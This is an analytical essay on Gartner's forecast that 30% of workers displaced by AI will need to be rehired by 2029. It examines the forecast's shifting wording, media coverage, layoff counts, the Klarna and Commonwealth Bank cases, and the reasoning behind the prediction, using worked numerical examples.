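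The October headline can be wrong only if companies keep their old planning methods. Gartner doesn't define an overhaul, and if half of companies carried one out, it would be unclear whether the condition had been met. The text below the headline doesn't include this condition. In the version that Gartner (2026) issued in Australia a day later, the rehiring happens "as organisations struggle" to match their workforce decisions to business needs, so Gartner presents poor planning as a fact. The condition in the headline also helps Gartner promote its planning framework in the rest of the release.

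Other details also changed. "Displaced" in June could include people who moved to another job in the same company, whereas the later versions cover only people who lost their jobs. The cost of rehiring was "higher" in June, "significantly higher" in September and "higher" again in October. Gartner doesn't explain these changes. Since the figure stayed the same, the most likely reason seems to be that different analysts worded one forecast loosely, not that Gartner had new evidence.

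The October text comes closest to a checkable prediction, but it would still need a defined group, a margin and an exact date. For example, a researcher could count everyone large US companies laid off in 2026 because AI had taken over their work. The forecast would hold if, by 31 December 2029, those companies had hired 25% to 35% as many people to do the same work. The data would be hard to get, since companies have little reason to announce that they are refilling jobs they once gave to AI.

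### Who or what comes back

"Rehired" can mean at least three things:

- The same person returns to the company.
- The company fills the same role again, with anyone.
- The company hires someone to do similar work under a new job title.

All three wordings refer to employees, which suggests that the same people return. But in the June interview, Gartner says that many "roles" may need to be rehired, and advises HR chiefs to discuss this with their CEO. In the September release, Gartner says rehiring will be expensive partly because recruitment, training and onboarding costs are rising. A former employee would need less training than a newcomer, so this explanation fits new people filling the roles better than former employees returning.

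The choice of meaning can greatly change the result. Suppose the customer-support company lays off the 13 agents its drafting tool has freed. Two years later it takes back one of them, hires three newcomers as support agents, and hires two "AI quality specialists" to check replies, a task the agents used to do themselves.

| Meaning of "rehired" | Number counted | Share of the 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Same person returns | 1 | 8% |
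| Same role filled again, by anyone | 4 | 31% |
| Similar work, under any title | 6 | 46% |

Gartner's forecast would look far too high, almost exactly right or too low, depending on which meaning is used. The broadest meaning is the hardest to apply. If the company has 20% more customers than two years earlier, it might have hired those six people even if the layoffs had gone perfectly. Someone would also have to decide whether to count contractors, or staff in a cheaper country who do the same work for half the pay.

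An executive mainly wants to know whether the company will have to pay for the work again, so refilled roles and new titles both matter. The people who lost their jobs can take comfort only in the first meaning, because under the other two, Gartner's forecast could come true without any of them getting their jobs back.

### The February forecast about companies

Gartner made an earlier rehiring forecast that is easy to confuse with the 30% one. On 2 February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed headcount cuts to AI will rehire staff to do "similar functions, but under different job titles". This forecast explicitly uses the broadest meaning of "rehire".

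The forecast's scope is less clear. The headline limits it to companies that cut customer service staff, but the first sentence covers any company that attributed cuts to AI. Gartner probably intended the customer service version, because the analysts quoted specialise in that field. The release also cites an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, of whom only 20%, or about 64, had reduced their number of agents because of AI. If each of those leaders represented one company, the forecast would mean that about 32 of the companies rehire someone.

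The February forecast counts companies, while the 30% forecast counts people. Suppose ten firms each lay off 100 people because of AI, and five of them later rehire ten people each. The February forecast is right because half of the firms have rehired, but only 50 of the 1,000 workers, or 5%, have been rehired. The February forecast would still be right if those five firms rehired only one person each, or 0.5% of the workers in total.

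Both forecasts could still be right. If the same five firms rehired 60 people each, the total would be 300, or 30% of everyone laid off. But those firms would then have reversed more than half of their cuts, which seems a much bolder prediction than either forecast alone. The 30% forecast has a later deadline, so more firms could start rehiring after 2027, and each would need to rehire fewer people. If all ten firms were rehiring by 2029, each would need to bring back only 30.

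The forecasts also cover different groups. The February forecast covers companies that blamed AI for their cuts, whether or not AI was the real reason. Kathy Ross, one of the analysts in that release, said that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. The September and October forecasts cover only people whom AI replaced. If a company cut jobs because sales were falling, blamed AI, and hired again when sales recovered, it would count toward the February forecast but shouldn't count toward the 30%.

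### How headlines changed the claim

Some press coverage lost these distinctions. Kaplan's headline, *Half Of AI Job Cuts Will Be Reversed By 2027, Gartner Says*, refers to half of job cuts instead of half of companies, though the article's first sentence correctly refers to companies. In the example of ten firms, half of the job cuts would be 500 people, ten times the 50 who were rehired.

Some coverage also overstated the 30% forecast. Cawley (2026) rounded it up to "a third of employees" in the headline of *A costly mistake?*, as Gibson had done four days earlier. Human Resources Director's *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* left the percentage out of its opening sentence, which reads as if everyone laid off because of AI will need to be rehired, though the next sentence gives the correct figure.

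Other reports changed the strength of the claim or the people it covers. In *30% of AI-displaced workers may need to be rehired by 2029*, Dhruvaraj (2026) softened "will need" to "may need" and wrote that companies could end up rehiring 30% "of those employees", which implies that the same people return. In *AI rebounding will cost more*, Tilo (2026) called the forecast new in October, four months after the June interview, and used September's "will need to be rehired" instead of October's "will be rehired".

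Gartner caused some of this confusion by changing the wording and using "rehired" for both people and roles. None of the headlines mentioned that if companies need to rehire 30% of the people they replaced with AI, they don't need to rehire the other 70%.

### How many people this could mean

Gartner gives no number of layoffs, so the forecast has no absolute size. The usual source for a rough estimate is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts that employers announce. Its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), published six days before Gartner's September release, lists 116,175 job cuts since January for which employers cited AI. That was about 22% of all announced cuts, and more than for any other reason.

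By the end of November, the count had reached 142,393, according to CEO Magazyn Polska's *Zwolnienia związane z AI. W USA zapowiedziano 75 tys. cięć* (2026). The total since Challenger began tracking AI separately in 2023 was 214,218, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

| AI-attributed cuts announced in the US | Number | 30% of that number |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2026 | 116,175 | about 34,900 |
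| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | about 42,700 |
| 2023 to November 2026 | 214,218 | about 64,300 |

Even the largest of these results is smaller than the 75,321 job cuts of all kinds that US employers announced in November alone (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The final number could be much larger, because Gartner's forecast isn't limited to the United States and AI will probably lead companies to lay off more people before 2029.

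The count is a poor match for the forecast in other ways. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count records the reasons employers give for job cuts and doesn't independently measure the causes. Some companies cut jobs to free money for AI, without having AI that can do the work. If AI had replaced only half of the 142,393 people, 30% of them would be about 21,400 instead of 42,700.

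The count can also be too low, because it misses companies that freeze hiring or don't replace people who leave. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes this point about a similar tally by the bank Goldman Sachs, which reached 208,000 cuts from May 2023 to October 2026. Gartner's September and October forecasts also leave out these companies because they haven't laid anyone off, but a company that shrinks this way may also have to hire again.

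Timing is another problem, because Challenger counts announced cuts, including plans that take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of the jobs it plans to cut may still be filled in 2029, the year by which Gartner expects companies to have felt the need to rehire.

The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large companies can change the total, so the share of workers that employers eventually rehire may depend heavily on what those companies do.

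### What rehiring would cost

Gartner presents rehiring as a sign that companies cut "too deep and too soon". An example with invented figures shows that a company can rehire 30% of the people it laid off, pay them much more, and still save money overall.

If a firm lays off 100 people who each earn $100,000, it saves $10 million a year. If it later refills 30 of those posts at $130,000 each, the new salaries come to $3.9 million a year and the annual saving falls to $6.1 million. Recruiting and training the new staff at $50,000 per person adds a one-off cost of $1.5 million. At those salaries, the firm would have to refill 77 posts before the annual saving disappeared.

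This leaves out the cost of the AI, severance pay and lost output. If the AI costs $2 million a year to run, the annual saving falls to $4.1 million. If severance is $50,000 per person, the firm also pays $5 million at the start. The firm then takes longer to recover its money, but the layoffs can still pay off.

A fairer test of whether the firm cut too deeply is to compare it with one that laid off only 70 people and kept the 30 it turned out to need. The table assumes that the first firm rehires after one year and that both firms use the same AI.

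| Saving ($ million) | Lay off 100, rehire 30 | Lay off 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Year 2 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Year 3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Severance | −5.0 | −3.5 |
| Total | 15.7 | 17.5 |

The mistake costs the first firm $1.8 million over three years, and another $0.9 million in each later year that it pays the higher salaries. This loss supports Gartner's advice to plan cuts carefully. But it is small compared with the $15.7 million the firm has saved, so it doesn't support the stronger idea that the firm should have kept all 100 people.

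Lost output could reduce or erase the saving. The firm spends the first year without 30 people it needs, and if customers leave because nobody answers their complaints, the losses could easily exceed $1.8 million. They would have to reach $15.7 million over the three years to erase the saving. The example also counts only the firm's money, not the harm to the people who lost their jobs.

Layoffs can be a bad decision even if the firm rehires nobody. Suppose the 100 layoffs save $10 million a year in pay but drive away customers who brought in $12 million a year in profit. The firm is then $2 million a year worse off and may not be able to afford to hire anyone back. Those workers could count toward Gartner's September forecast, because the firm needs them, but not toward the October one.

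## Whether the reasons for rehiring hold

In its September release, Gartner gives its reasons for the rehiring prediction in only two sentences. Job cuts "deplete talent pipelines and erode institutional knowledge", and because labor force growth is "flat or declining worldwide", companies will compete for people and pay more to hire them. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. AI really replaced the workers.
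2. Companies cut more people than they could do without.
3. The cuts shrink the future supply of people who can do the work.
4. Labor is scarce because the labor force has stopped growing.
5. AI won't learn to do the missing work before 2029.

Gartner doesn't state the last premise, but the case for rehiring depends on it, because a company doesn't need its former staff if a better model can do their work.

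Scarce labor and a shortage of trained people mainly explain why Gartner expects rehiring to be expensive. The 30% figure depends more on how many workers AI replaced, how many of those workers their employers still needed, and how quickly AI improves.

### Who counts as replaced by AI

Gartner has cast doubt on the idea that AI replaced many workers. In its January list of trends for HR chiefs, it said that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 happened because AI had made employees more productive. It gave no sample or method for this figure. It also said that some CEOs had cut jobs in the hope of returns from AI that might never arrive, and that some organisations would need to rehire for those roles.

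The 1% figure is narrow. It may leave out a chatbot that answers customers by itself, since that doesn't make any employee more productive. The figure is also old, and employers now attribute more job cuts to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced US job cuts attributed to AI in all of 2025, according to HCAMag's *When AI redundancies backfire*, and about 2.6 times as many in the first 11 months of 2026.

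The share of all layoffs that are due to AI also doesn't show how often employers blame AI wrongly, because that depends on how many layoffs they blame on AI. If 1,000 of every 100,000 layoffs are due to AI, at most a fifth of employers' claims are true if they blame AI for 5,000, but all of them could be true if they blame it for only 1,000.

Employers have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, since investors may prefer to hear about AI rather than weak sales. Forrester, a research firm that competes with Gartner, calls this "AI washing". According to HCAMag, Forrester believes some companies attribute financially motivated layoffs to AI they plan to introduce later. This is an analyst's judgment, without a count of such companies. The Bank for International Settlements paper described under Shift 4 is better evidence, because it found that AI raised productivity at European firms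 with no job losses in the short run. But that finding is an average across thousands of firms, so a few may have replaced workers with AI, and the AI they used was older than today's.

Employers can also understate the role of AI. Blaming AI can anger unions and politicians, so some companies may prefer a vaguer word such as "restructuring".

All this affects the forecast's denominator, the group in which 30% of people will supposedly need to be rehired. The invented figures below show the effect for 1,000 people whose employers said AI had replaced them.

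| | Laid off | Rehired | Share rehired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took over the work | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Employer blamed AI, but it did not take over the work | 800 | 280 | 35% |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

Gartner's September wording covers only employees laid off "due to replacement by AI", which is the first row, where the rate is 10%. The forecast would be exactly right if it covered every layoff blamed on AI. The difference between the rows is plausible, because a company is more likely to want people back if nothing took over their work. False claims about AI would therefore make the forecast look more accurate on the broader count, while leaving fewer people in the group Gartner described.

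### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot, but then reversed the decision. A spokesperson admitted that the bank's first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and said that the roles were not redundant. The case closely fits Gartner's warning about cuts that are "too deep and too soon".

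The bank has cut far more jobs since then. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) lists about 300 cuts early in 2026, plans for another 176 in July, and at least 172 in September. The Finance Sector Union put the total for the year at more than 1,000. The bank said more than 500 people whose roles it cut had moved to other jobs there. It also has a $90 million program to build employees' skills. If the union's total and the bank's count are both right, perhaps half of the affected people stayed, which resembles Gartner's "talent remix".

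Neither side says how many of the 2026 roles AI replaced. In July, the union accused the bank of advertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied. The case shows that a company can misjudge an AI tool, but the 45 restored roles are only about 4% of the jobs in question (45 ÷ 1,045), which doesn't support a figure as high as 30%.

Other Australian banks are cutting jobs too. Since September 2025, the four largest have cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). ANZ accounts for 3,500 of these. NAB announced 1,500 job cuts in October, then postponed them until late January.

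It is too early to say whether these cuts will last. If they do, that won't prove that AI is doing the work, because the banks may be paying people in other countries to do it. Ed Husic, who chairs the parliamentary committee questioning the banks' chief executives, said the banks were cutting Australian jobs and getting the work done offshore.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is probably the best-known example of a company that supposedly regretted replacing people with AI. It said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. By May 2025, as Kaplan recounts, it had acknowledged that it still needed people for cases such as fraud disputes and complicated bills, and started hiring a small number of skilled agents.

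Klarna's hiring of human agents was only a small reversal. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski wanted customers always to be able to talk to a person. He was testing a group of employees who could log in and work remotely, and hoped they would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whose work Klarna outsourced. The new agents would therefore mainly replace other people rather than the chatbot. Siemiatkowski also rejected reports of a retreat, and OODAloop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him as saying that Klarna was giving AI more customer service work.

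Later in 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna's chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. These are Klarna's own figures, and it has promoted its AI so heavily that it has reason to choose flattering ones. Kate Leggett, a Forrester analyst, said Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. Siemiatkowski partly agreed, telling Customer Experience Dive that there had been "too much focus on cost", but he also said customers were very satisfied with the agents Klarna hires directly. Klarna seems to have used AI more for simple enquiries while learning that it had neglected the difficult ones.

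Klarna has kept its smaller workforce. Computer Weekly reported that it went from about 5,500 employees to fewer than 3,000, mostly by not replacing people who left. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs, because about 20% of staff leave each year. At that rate, if Klarna hired nobody, it would fall from 3,000 to 1,920 in two years (3,000 × 0.8²). To reach 2,000 over four years, it would need to shrink by just under 10% a year, replacing about half of the people who leave.

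Klarna is therefore the clearest case here of a lasting reduction, but most of that reduction falls outside Gartner's forecast, which covers only people who were laid off. Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna did lay off some workers in 2024. The forecast is also hard to apply to the outsourced agents, because they worked for other companies and Klarna could stop using them without laying off any of its own employees.

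Famous cases are a poor guide to how common reversals are, because a bank that admits an error is more likely to make news than a company that manages well after cutting 45 jobs. Companies that quietly refill posts are just as easy to miss. A fair test would follow every company that announced AI-related cuts in a given year.

### Visier's 5.3% and Forrester's 55%

Journalists often cite the forecast alongside figures from Forrester and from Visier, which sells software for analysing workforce data, but the four figures measure different things.

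| Figure | What it counts | Out of which group |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: 30% | People who will need to be rehired by 2029 | Employees laid off because AI replaced them |
| Visier: 5.3% | People rehired by their former employer | All terminated employees, for any reason |
| Forrester: 55% | Employers that regret their decision | Employers that restructured for AI |
| Forrester: half | Layoffs that employers will "quietly" reverse | Layoffs that employers attributed to AI |

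Visier's figure of 5.3% comes closest to measuring actual rehiring. HCAMag, citing Axios, says the rate has recently risen after staying fairly stable since 2018. Visier's head of research, Andrea Derler, took the rise as a sign of AI-driven hiring and firing. But former employees returned to their old companies long before AI chatbots existed, so AI could explain at most the recent rise, not the full 5.3%.

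Gartner's 30% could be right even though it is nearly six times Visier's rate. Suppose that 1% of terminated employees lost their jobs to AI and 30% of them returned, while 5% of everyone else did. The overall rate would be 5.25% (0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 5%), almost the same as Visier's. It would also be close to Visier's if 5.3% of both groups returned. An average over all terminated employees is therefore weak evidence about such a small group. Visier's figure also covers only people who go back to the same employer, so it misses a company that fills the old role with a newcomer.

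Forrester's 55% is the share of employers that regret layoffs. Kaplan, who quotes it, gives no sample size or survey question. An employer might regret cutting too many people, choosing the wrong ones or handling the announcement badly, and only the first clearly creates a need to rehire. If every employer had laid off the same number of people and only the regretful ones rehired, each would have to bring back about 55% of the people it laid off to reach Gartner's 30% (0.30 ÷ 0.55). Many would probably bring back far fewer.

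Forrester also expects rehiring, forecasting that half of AI-attributed layoffs will be "quietly reversed", but it disagrees with Gartner about cost. Forrester expects the jobs to return "offshore or at lower wages", whereas Gartner expects companies to pay significantly more. Both can be right in different cases, since a bank might find cheaper support agents abroad and also have to pay extra for a fraud specialist who knows its systems. A CIO budgeting for rehiring needs to know which outcome is more likely, but neither firm has published evidence that would settle it.

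### Young workers and the supply of talent

A talent pipeline is the flow of people who learn a job at junior level and later fill more senior posts. Gartner's claim that layoffs deplete this pipeline is plausible because, as Gartner (2026) noted in May, AI is taking over the simple tasks that juniors learn from.

Three studies published in 2026 give mixed evidence on young workers. The worst result comes from a US study, *No Widespread Displacement*, published in August by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find the same damage across the whole workforce.

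The Banque de France reported in October that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak job market may explain at least some of the decline.

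The American and French findings fit the idea of a narrowing pipeline. The Canadian finding is a reason not to assume that AI is the cause. Whatever the cause, a company that needs people with three years' experience in 2029 will struggle to find them if employers hired too few beginners in 2026. But if the cause was a weak economy, a company couldn't have prevented the shortage just by avoiding AI layoffs.

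A more serious mismatch between these studies and Gartner's argument is that companies can narrow the pipeline without laying off anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. Gartner has recommended something close to this. In November 2025, Gartner (2025) quoted one of its analysts advising CIOs to start "restraining new hiring", especially for roles with simple tasks, and to move existing staff to work that brings in revenue. A company that followed this advice would avoid layoffs but might still run short of trained people later.

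The timing also weakens the forecast. Someone who fails to get a first job at 22 in 2026 would otherwise have had only about three years' experience by 2029. Companies can usually train a support agent in months, so they could fill that gap quickly. A shortage of senior engineers or lawyers would take longer to develop and might not be visible until the 2030s.

In the short run, layoffs add trained people to the market, which should make hiring easier. The effect fades as those people retire, lose touch with the work or change careers. In its January list, Gartner predicted that workers in software, finance and professional services would look to move into skilled trades. A company that wants to rehire a former programmer may find that she now earns enough as an electrician to stay in that trade.

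### Labor force growth

The labor force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Gartner's phrase "labor force growth flat or declining worldwide" can mean that the labor force is still growing, but by a smaller percentage each year, or that it is shrinking.

The world's labor force is still growing. The International Labour Organization estimates that it numbered roughly 3.7 billion people in the mid-2020s and was growing by about 1%, or around 37 million people, a year. If growth slowed to 0.9% the next year, the labor force would still gain about 34 million. Gartner's sentence is therefore defensible if it refers to the growth rate, which was higher in past decades, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the world is running out of workers.

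Population forecasts suggest the same. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projected that the world's population would grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It also found that the population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas, including China, Germany and Japan. Much of the growth will be in Africa and South Asia, but many of Gartner's clients recruit in richer countries, where the premise is much stronger.

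But an ageing population doesn't always mean a smaller labor force. Japan's labor force grew in the decade to 2024 even though its working-age population shrank, because more women and older people worked. Immigration can have the same effect. These sources of labor have limits, but they can easily make a difference over a period as short as 2026 to 2029.

Demography may also matter less for the jobs that AI is replacing. Many are done on a screen or a phone, so companies can move them abroad more easily than nursing or construction. If a company in Germany can hire support agents in a country with a growing workforce, Germany's ageing population won't necessarily raise the cost of rehiring. Language, time zones and privacy rules limit hiring abroad, and it won't help a company that needs someone who already knows its customers and systems. But the option makes Forrester's expectation of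 cheaper replacements at least as plausible as Gartner's expectation of costly ones.

Scarcity also depends on demand. If companies want fewer programmers because of AI, programmers can be easy to hire even in a country with a shrinking population.

### Whether AI will learn the missing work first

The unstated premise may be the most doubtful, given how quickly AI improved in 2026. In February, Emily Potosky of Gartner said that AI "simply isn't mature enough" to fully replace the expertise, empathy and judgment of human agents. By the end of the year, AI agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Those gains may not carry over to calming an angry customer, but Potosky's judgment of the tools of early 2026 is weak evidence about what tools will be able to do in 2029.

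A simple calculation shows how much the speed of AI improvement matters. Suppose a company lays off 100 people and finds it still needs the work of 30, and that better AI takes over a fixed share of the remaining work each year.

| Share of missing work that AI takes over each year | People needed at first | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 28.5 | 27.1 | 25.7 |
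| 25% | 30 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| 50% | 30 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 |

If the company's staffing gap shrank by 25% a year, a gap of 30 people would fall to about 13 after three years. The gap would have to start at about 71 people to still be 30 by then. A company that expected its gap to shrink this quickly could cover it with overtime or temporary staff instead of rehiring permanently.

How much this weakens the forecast depends on how its wording is read. Gartner says that people "will need to be rehired" by 2029, so a need in 2027 could count even if AI removed it a year later. If the forecast is about how many people companies will still need in 2029, fast progress is a much bigger problem.

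The best reply to this objection is that companies don't always use what AI can do. The surveys described under Shift 4 suggest that few organisations have deployed AI at scale, and that most executives had seen no effect on productivity by early 2026. Companies need time to connect AI to their systems, check its work and change their procedures.

But this delay supports Gartner's forecast less than it first appears. A company that has laid people off because AI replaced them must already use AI, and it may be able to switch to a better model in weeks without repeating the original installation. Slow adoption mainly affects companies that haven't replaced anyone yet, and the forecast doesn't count those companies. Giving the AI new types of work, such as approving refunds as well as drafting replies, would still take longer because the company would need new permissions and tests.

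Companies are also buying the technology quickly. In May, Gartner forecast that spending on AI agent software would rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. Spending is better evidence of what companies intend than of what they achieve, since a company can pay for software that its staff hardly use, but these figures don't suggest that companies will be content with the AI they have now.

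Gartner's case is stronger on cost. In the Australian version of its October release, Gartner wrote that "just because AI can do something, doesn't mean it will", and that as costs rise, companies are concentrating AI on the work that matters most to their strategy. Gartner comes closest here to stating the missing premise. If an AI agent can resolve a complicated complaint for $12 and a person can do it for $8, the company has a reason to hire the person, however capable the AI is. That reason weakens if the price of AI falls or if rehiring is as expensive as Gartner expects.

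Some of the missing work may also depend on institutional knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why the support company waits 24 hours before refunding a duplicate charge. Even a better model can't get this from its training. A former employee has an advantage here, though it might be enough for one to return for a month to explain the old procedures.

### More jobs, but for whom

In November 2025, Gartner predicted that AI's effect on global jobs would be neutral through 2026 and that AI would create more jobs than it destroys by 2028. It repeated the forecast in May 2026, saying that job gains would outnumber losses "beginning in 2028". In another release that month, it predicted that "autonomous business", in which machines act with more independence, would create more jobs than it eliminates by 2028 to 2029. Its analyst Helen Poitevin gave two reasons: demographic decline and the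 need for people in high-stakes situations where customers want someone they can trust.

If these forecasts are right, companies will compete harder for workers around the time Gartner predicts rehiring. That would support Gartner's claim about cost. But the forecasts don't add independent evidence, because they also assume there will be plenty of work that AI can't do.

A net gain in jobs doesn't mean that laid-off workers get theirs back. Suppose AI eliminates 100 support jobs in Manila and creates 60 jobs building data centres in Texas and 50 checking AI systems in London. That is a net gain of ten jobs, but perhaps none of the 100 support agents has the skills, the visa or the wish to take one of the new ones. Kaelyn Lowmaster, a Gartner HR analyst, said something similar in May: AI would bring more gains than losses but would "break down millions of careers".

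Companies may not want the old roles back either. In a December 2025 Gartner survey of 110 HR leaders, 40% said their organisations had eliminated outdated roles to suit changing business needs. If those roles really were outdated, the companies may hire again in 2029 and still have no place for the people who used to fill them.

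## How the rehiring prediction fits among the four shifts

The September release presents the rehiring prediction separately from the four shifts. Gartner makes the prediction near the top, gives its reasons, and warns that executives who use AI mainly to cut costs may cut too much. Paulman then advises them to develop a talent remix "instead". After this, Gartner introduces the shifts as changes that executives "must consider". The 75% prediction, by contrast, is part of Shift 4.

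The prediction describes what may happen to companies that use AI mainly to cut costs, and the shifts are what Gartner recommends they do instead. Gartner doesn't explain in the release how the two are connected, or claim that following the shifts would lower the 30%. The connection is closer for some shifts than for others.

| Problem in the warning | Matching shift | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
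| AI replaces workers | 1: AI as a toolmate | Close. Gartner tells companies to strengthen employees "rather than replace them" |
| Talent pipelines shrink | 2: a workforce that adapts | Loose. The shift develops current staff and doesn't mention hiring beginners |
| Institutional knowledge erodes | 3: context, judgment and meaning | Close in wording, but the causes differ |
| Companies take AI gains as savings | 4: compound value | Close. The 75% prediction draws the same contrast |

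The warning is about institutional knowledge that disappears when people leave, but in Shift 3 it can disappear even if everyone stays, because AI becomes part of the work. The customer-support company would be better protected against both if it recorded why it waits 24 hours before refunding a duplicate charge. But training the remaining agents would not replace beginners it never hired, so the link between talent pipelines and Shift 2 is the weakest.

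### The talent remix

The talent remix connects Gartner's warning about rehiring to its advice for CIOs. In September 2026, Gartner used the term to mean moving workers to new tasks, but it had previously used it differently.

| Text | What changes | Place of job cuts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Amazon | Resources move to other priorities | Part of the remix |
| January 2026, for HR chiefs | The "size and structure" of the workforce | Possible |
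| Undated page for executives | A company blends people, AI agents, contractors and digital avatars | Winners don't "cut staff" |
| September 2026, for CIOs | Workers move to new opportunities | The remix is the alternative to deep cuts |

The first row comes from HR Grapevine, which reported that Gartner saw Amazon's job cuts as part of a broader talent remix and not as AI layoffs. Gartner argued similarly in an undated article for Computer Weekly that well-known technology companies often cut jobs to move talent toward new AI businesses, and that most other companies aren't in that position. In January, Gartner told HR chiefs to carry out any layoffs humanely and to lead talent remix efforts in the longer term. The third row is from Gartner's *What AI in the Workforce Actually Means for Your Organization*.

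In all these uses, a company decides what work it needs and then rearranges its people to do it, but the uses differ on whether those people keep their jobs. A company that lays off 1,000 support agents and hires 1,000 engineers has carried out a talent remix in the Amazon sense but not in the September one. If Gartner doesn't count such cuts as AI layoffs, the rehiring prediction doesn't cover the 1,000 agents.

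The September version is hardest to follow for a company with surplus staff and no new work for them, which is a common problem. In 2018, the research firm HfS asked 120 corporate buyers what they would do with staff affected by automation. According to Horses for Sources' *Gartner fails spectacularly with its 180 degree flip*, 40% didn't know, 21% planned to retrain them for analytics and 16% planned to have them help manage new technology. The poll is old and covered only people at one event, but better AI has probably made the question harder.

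Such a company could keep paying surplus staff until enough people leave on their own. Suppose the support company has 100 agents who each cost $60,000 a year, 20% of them leave each year, and it replaces none of them.

| Agents freed by AI | Time until the surplus is gone | Pay for surplus staff |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | About 7 months | About $240,000 |
| 60 | About 4 years | About $6.3 million |

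The company can afford to wait in the first case but may not be able to in the second. Waiting also means hiring no beginners, which shrinks the talent pipeline that Gartner wants to protect. The other way to avoid layoffs is to create new work, for example by offering customers a repair service. That is an investment in a new business, which the company should expect to earn enough to pay for the people it moves there. If the company can't find such a business, the September advice offers no obvious alternative to a layoff, and the January advice on carrying out layoffs humanely becomes more useful.

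### Whether the shifts depend on the prediction

The shifts could be good advice even if companies rehire almost nobody. A well-designed toolmate might still help agents resolve more enquiries, and shared components might still make the next application cheaper.

Companies that follow all four shifts could also rehire many people because they are succeeding. Even if the support company keeps good records, trains its staff and reinvests its gains, it may lay off 13 agents and then need ten of them back after winning a large new client.

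The 30% figure also wouldn't necessarily fall if more companies followed Gartner's advice. Suppose ten companies each lay off 100 people because of AI. Five are careful and later need to rehire 10% of those people, while five are careless and need to rehire 50%. Together they need to rehire 300 of 1,000, or 30%. If the careful companies instead adopt the shifts and lay off nobody, only the careless companies' layoffs are counted, and the share rises to 50%. Gartner's forecast would then look too low, even though half as many people had lost their jobs.

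A better test would follow companies that made similar AI-related cuts, some of which had already put the shifts into practice. The connection would hold if those that had adopted the shifts later had to refill a smaller share of the posts than the others, without losing more customers or making more mistakes. The test should include customer losses and mistakes because a company can also avoid rehiring by letting its service get worse.

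A large employer could run a stronger test by randomly choosing which departments adopt the shifts before it decides on cuts. If adopting them reduced the share of cut posts that were refilled from 30% to 15%, a study would need about 120 cut posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because one manager often decides about many posts at once. Testing each shift separately would be even more useful, because recording institutional knowledge might reduce rehiring while buying smart glasses might not.

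### The October planning framework

In October, Gartner's HR analysts attached the same 30% to different advice. According to Caitlyn McDonough, one of those analysts, many organisations decide how many people to let go before they understand what the work requires. Gartner recommends a framework for strategic workforce planning with five phases:

1. Identify the workforce capabilities that matter most to the company's strategy.
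2. Forecast how much work there will be and the capacity it will need.
3. Assess the future supply of workers, including what AI can do.
4. Measure the gaps and compare ways to fill them by cost, risk and speed.
5. Set up governance to prioritise and fund workforce investments.

Gartner advises HR chiefs to try this on one or two business capabilities before extending it. The framework fits the rehiring prediction better than the four shifts do, because it deals directly with how many people a company needs. That number is easy to get wrong. The support company's AI tool lets 87 agents handle the old workload, so the company lays off 13. If enquiries then grow by 5%, it needs 105 ÷ 1.15 agents, or about 91. An error of only 5% in its workload estimate means it has to refill four of the 13 posts, or 31%.

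A small forecasting error can therefore produce a rehiring rate like Gartner's, even if the AI works perfectly and no knowledge is lost. Phase 2 might have prevented that error, but none of the four shifts would have unless the people using them had also forecast demand.

Gartner's evidence for the framework comes from a July 2026 survey of 297 CHROs. Only 19% of their organisations, or about 56, had workforce planning that effectively helped leaders understand how work was changing, account for AI and adjust their talent plans. These organisations were 1.4 times more likely to exceed their revenue goals and 1.5 times more likely to exceed their cost goals.

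If 40% of the other organisations exceeded their revenue goals, 56% of the effective planners did. With so few effective planners, the true gap could be from about 2 to 30 percentage points, even if the sample were random. Good planners may also set more realistic goals, which are easier to beat, and a CHRO whose company has just had a good year may rate its planning more highly. Gartner reports no figures on layoffs or rehiring from this survey, so the results don't show that the framework would reduce either.

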